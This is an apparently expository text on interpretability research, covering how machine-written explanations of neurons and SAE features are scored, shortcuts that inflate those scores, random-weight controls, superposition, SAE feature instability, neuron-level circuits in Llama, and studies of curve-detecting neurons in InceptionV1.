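The procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. On a subset that people had also labelled, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This comparison is biased towards the machine, because its descriptions had been selected using the same kind of score and the human ones had not. Choi and colleagues also calculated the scores on the 20 texts that activated a neuron most strongly plus five random ones, so being too broad would seldom have lowered a description's score much.

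Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first posted in November 2025, asked whether a model can learn to describe its own features. They took an SAE feature's direction from Llama-3.1-8B, inserted it into an explainer model as though it were a word in the prompt, and trained the explainer to output the feature's existing label. Then they tested it on 1,550 features it hadn't seen. A language model judged how similar the new description was to the existing label. The researchers also had the explainers describe full activations, meaning the whole list of numbers for a token, and scored those descriptions by simulation. Both scores are out of 100:

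| Explainer | Similarity to existing label | Simulation score, full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained translation step | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

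Li and colleagues call this privileged access, because the model explains itself better than a larger or unrelated model does. But a closely related model did just as well. Much of the advantage may come from similar internal coding, since the 70B model's similarity score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers trained a step to translate between the two models' activations. The existing labels also came from automated methods, so an explainer that reproduces them perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

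One way around that problem is to test explainers on functions whose correct description is known. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Singh, Hsu and coauthors that summarises the phrases a function responds to most. On artificial functions built around descriptions such as "contains sarcasm", the method recovered the right description 88% of the time, and about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the texts. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are too high, because the texts the method searched came from the same dataset as the descriptions. Real neurons are also likely to be messier than functions built around one phrase.

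### What an audit of the best explanations found

Huang and colleagues tested Bills and colleagues' method on its highest-scoring explanations. They reported that about 1,700 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, and drew 300 of them at random.

For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and write a sentence around each, to see whether the neuron fired on all of them. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them, to see whether the neuron fired on anything else. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the rest along with the ambiguous ones.

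The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron didn't fire on about a third of the strings that matched its explanation, and half of the strings it did fire on fell outside the explanation. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled "reflexive pronouns" fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". The explanations were still better than chance, since pairing them with neurons at random gave an F1 of zero.

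Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the explanations from the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. A higher threshold might have improved recall. The choice of threshold is a weaker explanation for the low precision, because those neurons did not fire at all on plain examples of what their explanations described.

Among the 300 neurons, which had all originally scored between 0.8 and 1, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. A label that scored 0.95 is therefore no more trustworthy than one that scored 0.82. The original score could still help tell good labels from terrible ones, because a range that narrow weakens almost any correlation.

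Their example of how a bad label gets a good score is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If half of the test strings contain "2000" and half contain "2001", the precision is 0.5, the recall is 1 and the F1 is 0.67. The original score, however, used five texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The strongest texts all contain "2000", where the label is right. The mistake can only show up if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is

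$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.005$$

In about 199 of 200 cases, GPT-4 could predict every activation correctly from a label that is half wrong, and the label would get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether groups of neurons with similar explanations did better than single ones. They trained a simple classifier on each group's activations to predict whether a string belonged to the explanation, and did the same for random groups:

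| Neurons in the group | F1, chosen by explanation | F1, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons the explanations hardly help, because a trained classifier can get nearly as much from 16 neurons picked blindly.

The other half of the audit tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. Huang and colleagues picked four kinds of concept (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), together covering about 80,000 of the explanations, and found tasks that depend on each. For numbers, one task was to convert miles to kilometres by continuing "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" with "3.2". For locations, the task was to name a country's capital. They then performed interchange interventions on a growing share of the neurons, from 1% to 100%, and counted how often the answer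 changed as it should. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely each neuron's activations followed the concept in the test inputs.

Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks. The exception was the numbers task, where they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. An engineer who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would therefore usually have done about as well by choosing at random.

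At least part of this failure comes from the explanations rather than the neurons. Swapping every feed-forward neuron changed the answers on all the tasks, and in the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept produced 80% of the effect. The explanations didn't identify these neurons. The comparison with GPT-4 slightly favors the activation-based method, which had access to the test inputs, while the explanations came from other texts. The results also come from one old model, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that they apply to newer architectures.

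### Scores that need no explanation

Feldhus and Kopf raise a more basic worry about simulation, that a high score might reflect the simulator's own ability to spot patterns in the text, with little help from the explanation. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for even simpler ways to get a high score. He wrote rules that use neither the explanation nor the text and ran them on public evaluation data.

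One of Chen's datasets consisted of 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a website that stores machine-written explanations and their scores. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the ninth token, because the software had cropped the text around the strongest activation. The ninth token was therefore almost always marked in activating passages and almost never in the others. Chen's rule, which answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages) of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838.

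Counting the marks alone gave a score of 0.969. Neuronpedia says it marks random tokens in non-activating texts in the same proportion as in activating ones, but Chen calculated an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating texts and 1.9 on activating ones. The software counted every active token to set the number of marks for a non-activating text, but in activating texts it marked only tokens with at least 30% of the maximum activation.

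The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were in random places, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is not significantly better than the language models. The counting rule is safer evidence because the count doesn't depend on where those marks were. The current version of EleutherAI's pipeline also gives away the answer, because it marks the same position in every non-activating passage. A rule that checks that position scores 0.978.

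Chen showed that a score of 0.838 on this test can't by itself be evidence for an explanation, since a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher. This doesn't show that the language models used such a rule. The ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each scorer, and in those cases the models seldom followed it. It is less clear whether the number of marks influenced them.

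Chen found something similar in Bills and colleagues' data. Their files list the five texts that most strongly activate each neuron first, so he predicted an activation of 1 throughout those five and 0 everywhere else. On 400 neurons, this rule gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it wasn't given the order of the texts. The result still shows how much of the score a simulator can get by telling strongly activating texts from random ones, without knowing which words matter.

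Chen splits the correlation into two parts to separate these skills:

$$r=\sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat b)}\;r_{\text{within}}+\sqrt{b\,\hat b}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The share of variation between texts is $b$ for the real activations and $\hat b$ for the predicted ones. A simulator that gives every token in a text the same value predicts no variation within texts, so it can score at most $\sqrt{b}$. This limit averaged 0.288 across the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's score.

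To test whether any scorer uses the explanation, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. For each of 49 features, he used about five windows that activated the feature and five random ones. Always choosing the best fixed position now scored only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model with an undisclosed design that chooses between listed answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them between features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from the within-text part. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, but it did no better than a rule that used the best position for each feature.

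So explanations, including the old ones, do carry information. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with GPT-4's explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. The shortcuts seem to affect how high features score more than how they rank. Chen found that Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's passages than on the natural windows (0.478 against 0.331), but the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.732. His preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had changed the ranking. With one scorer and 49 features, it could easily have missed a partial change.

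### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test that many saliency maps had failed to machine-written explanations. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and randomized models, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write explanations of the features and score them by fuzzing.

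In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In smaller models the trained network scored higher, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and coauthors that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token with fresh random numbers, so the same word gave the network a different input each time. Those scores fell almost to chance. This also suggests that their scorer was not relying on where the marks were placed, because the marks in this control presumably came from the same code.

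A random network can do so well because, although it has learned nothing, it still turns the same token into similar numbers each time. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on one particular word, and "the word 'on'" is then an accurate explanation that is easy to score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained network, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random networks.

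Heap and colleagues' results undermine the inference from a high average score to the claim that the SAE has found something the network learned. They don't show that the trained network's explanations are false, since the label "the word 'on'" can be true of features in both networks. Nor do they show that the trained network's features are no better than a random network's. The experiments covered SAE features in ordinary text, not single neurons. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that on chess games, other researchers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

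### The controls a score needs

A simulation, detection or fuzzing score means little without something to compare it with. These studies suggest three comparisons:

| Control | What the tester does | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanations | Scores each neuron with another neuron's explanation | The scorer is not using the content of the explanation |
| Best rule that ignores the explanation | Tries rules based on position, marks and order on the same items | The way the items were built gives the answers away |
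| Untrained network | Repeats the whole procedure on the same design with random weights | The score doesn't depend on anything the network learned |

The shuffled explanations should include some on similar subjects. If a neuron that responds to years scores well with the explanation "years" and badly with "cooking terms", that result only requires the scorer to identify the general subject. Replacing "cooking terms" with "dates" or "prices" makes the test harder.

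Testers should choose the explanation-free rules before seeing the results, or say that they didn't. If the scorer was trained on this kind of data, they should also train a copy that never sees an explanation. Chen did this with a small model trained on Neuronpedia's passages. On new features, the model scored 0.526 with explanations and the copy scored 0.438 without them, so learning which words tend to activate features was enough to get 83% of the score. Choi and colleagues trained their simulator in a similar way, and a copy trained without descriptions would show how much of their 0.61 depends on the descriptions.

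Comparison with an untrained network matters when someone claims that training produced the neuron's response. It matters less when the claim is only about which inputs activate the neuron, because a neuron with random weights might really fire only on the word "on". The tester should also compare neurons whose labels are similarly complex, so that easy single-word labels don't set the standard for abstract ones.

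A wrong label can still pass all of these controls. If a neuron fires only on "2000", the label "2000 and 2001" would score far better than another neuron's explanation, and on well-built items it would beat any rule based on position or marks. Finding the mistake requires running the network on a sentence that contains "2001".

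## Deciding whether the single neuron is the right unit

A researcher can fix the label "2000 and 2001" by shortening it to "2000". For other neurons no short phrase works, and the problem may be the choice of unit. The network may spread a property over several neurons, or one neuron may hold parts of several properties. A researcher who can't tell whether the label or the unit is wrong may keep rewording a label when no wording will work, or give up on a neuron that only needed a better label.

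### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network has to represent dogs, cars and boats. A dog produces the activations (1, 0), a car produces (0, 1) and a boat produces (0.7, 0.7). If a picture contains more than one of these, the activations add up. This is a minimal case of superposition. The last column of the table is a direction that gives both neurons a weight of 0.7:

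| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Boat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Dog and boat | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.68 |
| Car and boat | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.68 |

With a firing threshold of 0.8, neuron 1 fires on every picture with a dog and on no others, so the label "dogs" has perfect precision and recall. But a boat normally brings the neuron to 0.7, and if the network represents one boat 1.2 times as strongly as usual, the neuron reaches 0.84 and fires. With a threshold of 0.6, it fires on all boats. If boats are as common as dogs and both are rare, the recall of "dogs" (the share of the neuron's firings that the label accounts for) then drops to about a half. The correlation between neuron 1 and dogs shows the problem without a threshold. If dogs and boats occur independently and equally often,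 it is $1/\sqrt{1+0.7^2}\approx 0.82$.

The direction is a better boat detector than either neuron. Its value is 0.98 for a boat and 0.7 for a dog or a car, so a threshold of 0.8 separates boats from the other two unless a dog and a car appear together, which raises the value to 1.4. Superposition works well only when features are rare. If each object appears in 1% of pictures, about 99% of the direction's firings involve a boat, but that share falls to 83% if each appears in 30%.

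No other direction solves this completely. A direction that stayed at zero on both dogs and cars would need weights of 0 and 0, so it would stay at zero on boats too. Activations of (1, 1) are also ambiguous for a sparse autoencoder, because they could mean a dog and a car or one strongly represented boat. It is trained to use few active units, so it would tend to represent them as a boat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that if two features always occur together, a method that only learns to rebuild activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. If dogs and cars always appeared together, the network would never produce (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its activations wouldn't show that dogs and cars were different things.

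### A poor phrase or a poor unit

Whether neuron 1 is a poor unit depends on the question. "Dogs, and less strongly boats" is a complete and correct answer to the question of what neuron 1 responds to. But neuron 1 is the wrong place to look for the network's representation of boats, however well someone describes the neuron.

A researcher can check whether the label is the problem by collecting the inputs where it mispredicts the neuron's activity and looking for something they share. If the neuron fires on foxes as well as dogs, "dogs and foxes" may be a better label, which the researcher can test on new inputs. The neuron may be the wrong unit if repeated revisions fail but the same method, with the same number of attempts, finds good labels for other units in the layer. If it finds none for any of them, the problem may be the method or the inputs.

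One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B looks like a useful unit with a poor label. Its activation can be positive or negative, and Choi and colleagues' automatic method had given each sign its own label. The positive label is about the word "podem", and the negative one is about "direct references to objects or concepts". In the Transluce study *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) came across this neuron while looking for what makes the model continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". It had the highest score of any neuron at the word "secretaries". They read the texts that activate it and found that its activation is negative on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive on plural verbs meaning "can" in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "podem". "Plural subjects" is a far more useful label for the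 negative side than "objects or concepts", and anyone who had judged the neuron by its old labels would have ignored it.

### Descriptions with several concepts

When a single phrase doesn't describe a neuron well, the smallest change is to keep the neuron as the unit and allow a longer description. In 2020 Mu and Andreas proposed combining concepts with "and", "or" and "not", as in "(dogs or boats) and not drawings". These logical formulas can include exceptions, and a program can check them against labelled inputs. Oikarinen and Weng use weighted sums of concepts, which also predict how strongly the neuron responds to each concept.

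The drawback of longer formulas is that there are many more of them, so one is more likely to fit by chance. A list of 1,000 concepts gives about nine billion formulas that join three concepts with "and", "or" or "and not". Under Yan and colleagues' error bound, with 500 relevant inputs and 95% confidence, any candidate's score could be off by about 0.10 when there are 1,000 candidates and by about 0.16 when there are nine billion.

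An explanation can also be a list of separate concepts, as in *NeuronScope* and PRISM, a method from 2025. In *NeuronScope*, GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions from the texts that activate the neuron most, then splits them into single conditions such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen condition up to five times, writing eight candidates each time, and keeps whichever best predicts the neuron's activations.

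The paper tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The lists averaged 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the lists raised the correlation with real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. But the paper compared the rewritten lists with the same lists before rewriting, so the scores don't show that a list works better than a single phrase.

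The counts are also weak evidence of how many things a neuron responds to, because the program clusters GPT-4o's sentences rather than the neuron's activations. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues' method had produced one description, of American cities with a university or similar institution, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* lists three concepts for it: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The last covers the other two, so this looks like one concept at three levels of breadth. The 200 neurons were also the most frequently active in each layer, so they may be less typical.

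Even a correct list of what a neuron fires on has limited uses. If the neuron fires equally often on five unrelated things, each firing has only a 20% chance of being a response to any particular one. The list still helps someone predict when the neuron will fire, but the neuron is too unreliable to use as an alarm for any one of the five.

A description explains nothing if it only records what the neuron has already done. A list of every input on which the neuron fired, for example, is accurate about those inputs but doesn't predict whether the neuron will fire on a new one. To check for this, a researcher can add one concept to the description at a time, score each version on inputs that weren't used to write it, and do the same for random directions. Suppose the neuron's IoU rises from 0.30 with one concept to 0.42 with two and 0.44 with three, while the average for random directions rises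 from 0.10 to 0.13 and 0.16. Adding a second concept raised the neuron's score by 0.12, compared with 0.03 for random directions, but adding a third raised it by only 0.02, compared with 0.03, so the description should stop at two concepts.

### What the larger units offer

The alternative is to change the unit. Each option has a price:

| Option | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical combination | States exceptions and overlaps for one neuron | So many candidates that some fit by chance |
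| List of concepts | Names unrelated triggers separately | A firing doesn't show which trigger was present |
| Group of neurons | Catches a property that several neurons share | Almost any large enough group carries the information |
| Direction | Can separate features that overlap in single neurons | Someone has to find the weights |
| SAE feature | Finds directions without labelled examples | Depends on the training run and leaves some activity out |
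| Circuit | Shows how units together produce an output | Covers one task and may be too large to read |

Groups can also become too large to summarise in a phrase. For example, in Huang and colleagues' swaps, one fifth of GPT-2 XL's first-layer neurons produced most of the effect.

### Directions in image models and in the brain

Klindt and colleagues compared single neurons with directions in an early layer of ResNet-50 that has 256 neurons. They found the directions with K-means, which groups images with similar activations and represents each group by its average. They used an image-similarity program to score each neuron and direction by how much its five most activating images resembled each other. The program's results agreed moderately well with people's choices in early layers (AUC up to 0.71).

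The K-means directions scored higher than the neurons and beat several other methods of finding directions, including an early sparse autoencoder. The advantage remained when the researchers used only the less interpretable half of the neurons, or only the more interpretable half. When they added two neurons' activations together, most pairs scored lower than the better neuron of the two, but a substantial minority scored higher. Neurons that were already easy to interpret had the least to gain, which suggests that they were reasonable units.

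The researchers repeated the comparison on two sets of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. One set covered 449 recording sites and 1,379 pictures of faces and objects, and the other covered 159 neurons in a face area and 2,100 pictures of faces. In both, the K-means directions made it easier to predict which images would produce a strong response. The second result is more surprising, because the study that collected those recordings had concluded that individual neurons there encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. The pattern also appeared in one person's brain scans, in every visual area the researchers compared. But each point in such a scan combines many neurons, so the scans can't show that directions are better than single neurons.

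The method itself favours directions, because k-means groups images that produce similar activations and the score rewards units whose top images look alike. The gap between neurons and directions also appeared in an untrained network, so training didn't create it. Training did change what the units responded to, as the best predictor of their responses shifted from colour to object labels. The study is good evidence that some directions not aligned with single neurons pick out coherent groups of images, but weaker evidence that the network uses those groups as units.

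### The missing curve detectors

A stronger argument for a larger unit is that it reveals something specific that single neurons lack. Gorton (2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers of InceptionV1, an image network. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at many orientations, but there were gaps between those orientations. Gorton tested the SAE features on artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

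Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

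The curves in the gaps are fairly convincing, because Gorton tested them with artificial stimuli, independently of how the SAE found them. The double-curve result is less convincing, because it depended on a setting she chose and she already expected a split. She calls the paper a "very early report" and says she doesn't defend the general trend systematically. She also didn't test whether the network uses the new features.

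### SAE features change between training runs

If an SAE recovered the network's own units, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing just the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and that people shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of what the model uses.

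For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They checked how often a feature from one SAE had a close match in the other 95, counting two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% reappeared almost every time, and about 10% almost never did. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and a much larger SAE, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

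A match under this rule is not strong evidence that two features mean the same thing. In the two-neuron example, the directions for dogs and boats have a cosine of 0.71, so the rule would count them as one feature. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, two directions are seldom that close by chance, but the directions for two related features might be.

Removing the stable features, those that kept reappearing, made GPT-2's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones had only a modest effect. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words. Their automatic explanations used the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

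The unstable features together spanned much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, much as dogs, cars and boats do in the two-neuron example. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The region may therefore be a better unit than any direction within it when too many features share the same few dimensions.

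More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately, accounting for 83% of their variation compared with 89%. Measuring stability can still reveal problems that explanation scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features no longer reappeared, even though their explanations could still get high scores.

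### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers build circuits from SAE features because they assume that a circuit of single neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies of circuits compared SAE features with the wrong numbers, using the outputs of a feed-forward layer instead of its hidden units. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to line up with individual units. This doesn't apply to the outputs, because the matrix $W_2$ mixes the hidden units to produce them. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs.

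Bolukbasi and colleagues studied numbers in BERT that also came after such a matrix. They found that annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in these "neurons", but this doesn't show how hidden units would compare with random directions.

To find a circuit, Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by how much a small change in that activation would affect the answer:

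$$\text{score}(v)=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the two sentences, and $m$ is the model's preference for "have" over "has". They calculated the second factor on a simplified copy of the model, then tested the highest-scoring neurons in the original. The test holds all the other neurons at their average activations and measures how much of the preference survives:

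$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{none})}$$

If the preference is 5 in the full model, 0 with every neuron at its average and 4.5 with only the circuit working normally, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, holding the circuit's neurons at their averages while everything else worked normally. If the circuit is complete, the preference should then disappear.

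On four kinds of sentence, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 feed-forward neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. In two Gemma-2 models, the neurons were only "competitive" with SAE features, so the case for neurons is strongest in Llama. The evidence is also limited to sentences that follow simple templates, and the attention layers worked normally throughout.

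A small circuit can still be hard to read. The researchers also looked for connections between neurons, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers found 257 neurons relevant to this task and selected 23 of them. These formed six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched groups an earlier study had found by using learned features in another model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in a way that fit the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other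 states. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 remain unexplained.

The clearest result comes from one neuron in the "say a capital" group, labeled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing only this neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions of this kind. A researcher who had already replaced the neurons with SAE features would have had no reason to test this neuron.

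### Comparing the neuron with its rivals

Hu and colleagues, who treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, don't require a search through every possible one. A fair comparison gives each unit the same test and the same effort:

1. State the question. If it is what a particular neuron responds to, larger units can't replace the neuron, and only the description can change. If it is which unit carries a property, the neuron has to compete.

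2. Divide the inputs into one part for choosing units and writing phrases and another for scoring them. Set the thresholds so that every unit fires on the same share of inputs, because IoU depends on how often a unit fires.

3. Revise the neuron's phrase using its errors. Allow every rival the same explainer, number of attempts and maximum length of description.

4. Repeat the procedure on about 100 random directions from the same layer, taken after the nonlinearity. If the neuron scores no better than most of them, its score gives no reason to treat it as a special unit.

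5. Choose the best groups of, say, 2, 5 and 20 neurons on the first part of the data, and compare them with random groups of the same sizes. A bigger group will usually do better, so the gain over random groups matters more than the score.

6. Train several SAEs with different random seeds and choose the best feature from each. An SAE with 16,384 features has more chances of a lucky match than a layer with a few thousand neurons, so score the chosen features only on the second part of the data. Report how often each one reappears.

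7. If the claim is about what the network uses, intervene on each unit with changes of similar size. Measure the effect on the relevant answers and on unrelated ones.

The likely results point to different next steps:

| Result on the unused inputs | What to do |
|---|---|
| A revised phrase scores well on the neuron | Keep the neuron, since the old phrase was the problem |
| Only a list of unrelated concepts scores well | Use the list to describe the neuron, but find another unit for an alarm |
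| A group or direction beats the neuron, and random ones of the same size don't | Use the larger unit |
| An SAE feature wins but rarely reappears | Use it as a tool if it works, without claiming that it is the network's own unit |
| Nothing scores well | Check the inputs and the concept before blaming the unit |

If the neuron and an SAE feature score about the same, the neuron is usually the better choice. It is part of the network itself, while the SAE is a second network that leaves out some of the activity and might learn different features if retrained.

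## Two cases carried through: curve neurons and colour neurons

The best case for treating a single neuron as a unit comes from image networks, where researchers have put a few neurons through many different tests. In 2020 and 2021 a team at OpenAI published detailed studies of ten neurons that respond to curves. In 2026 another study tested five units that respond to colours against its own explicit criteria. The curve and colour studies used different kinds of evidence, and each left out something the other included.

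### What the team claimed about curves

The ten neurons are in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Most researchers accept that image networks detect edges, but many doubt that they detect ears or faces. Curves interested the team partly because they fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw with a program, which makes responses to them easy to test.

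The team thought it was easy to show that a curve is present when one of these neurons fires strongly. They expected more disagreement about three other claims. Causality is the claim that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that often appears with curves. Despite the name, this claim is not about whether the network uses the neuron. Generality is the claim that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and across a wide range of radii. Purity is the claim that the neuron has no meaningful secondary function. The team also claimed that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

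### Computed images and photographs

When Olah and his coauthors computed images to excite the curve neurons, they got curves every time, even when the objective rewarded differences between the images. They regard this as evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, because the procedure adds only what makes a neuron fire more. It is also some evidence of purity, since the images for a neuron that responded equally to two unrelated things would probably have shown both. But computed images can't rule out a secondary function that produces only weak activations.

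This kind of evidence has another weakness. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that its researchers showed people can build high-performing networks with nearly arbitrary feature visualisations. Nobody had a reason to tamper with InceptionV1 in this way, so the result is only a weak reason to doubt the curves, but it does mean the pictures need support from other tests.

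The computed images also contained small lines that the team hadn't expected, sticking out from the curve at right angles like the teeth of a comb. The neurons may respond to these lines because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or because the lines help the network detect fur. The response may also be a side effect of how earlier neurons work. The team found none of these explanations clearly better than the others. Whatever the cause, the label "curve" leaves out a consistent part of what excites the neurons.

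For the photographs, the team concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379 (channel 379 of the layer). It fires on about 11% of the image patches it receives. The team looked at the sum before ReLU, which also shows how far the neuron is from firing:

| Sum before ReLU | Typical patches |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the computed image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, too flat or slightly off in orientation |
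| Near zero | Straight lines, patches with no arc, some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

The gradual change from good curves to bad ones supports the label across the whole range of activations, whereas the strongest examples alone cover only the top row. But many of the photographs that activate this neuron most strongly show clocks, so a reader could reasonably suspect that it detects clocks.

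To find out what in each photograph excited the neuron, the team split the neuron's sum into contributions from each earlier neuron at each position. They then computed an image that would excite the earlier neurons in proportion to these contributions. The resulting images showed curves, which suggests that the neuron was responding to the clock's rim rather than its hands or numerals.

### Purity at low activations

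Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The team had drawn the same number of patches from each band of activation. The labels separated cleanly by band, and the patches that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves.

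Cammarata had seen no curve in many of the patches that produced weak activations. But when the team computed images of the contributions for these patches, many showed a faint curve. Looking at so many curves had also begun to give him after-images, which made faint curves hard to judge. The team concluded that the neuron was better than he was at detecting curves in such cases.

That may be right, but the check is biased towards the label. The contributions include the neuron's own weights, and the largest positive weights lie along a curve, so a few scraps of texture that happened to excite the right earlier neurons could look like part of a curve. A better check would be to ask new annotators to look for faint curves in enlarged patches, without telling them which patches had activated the neuron.

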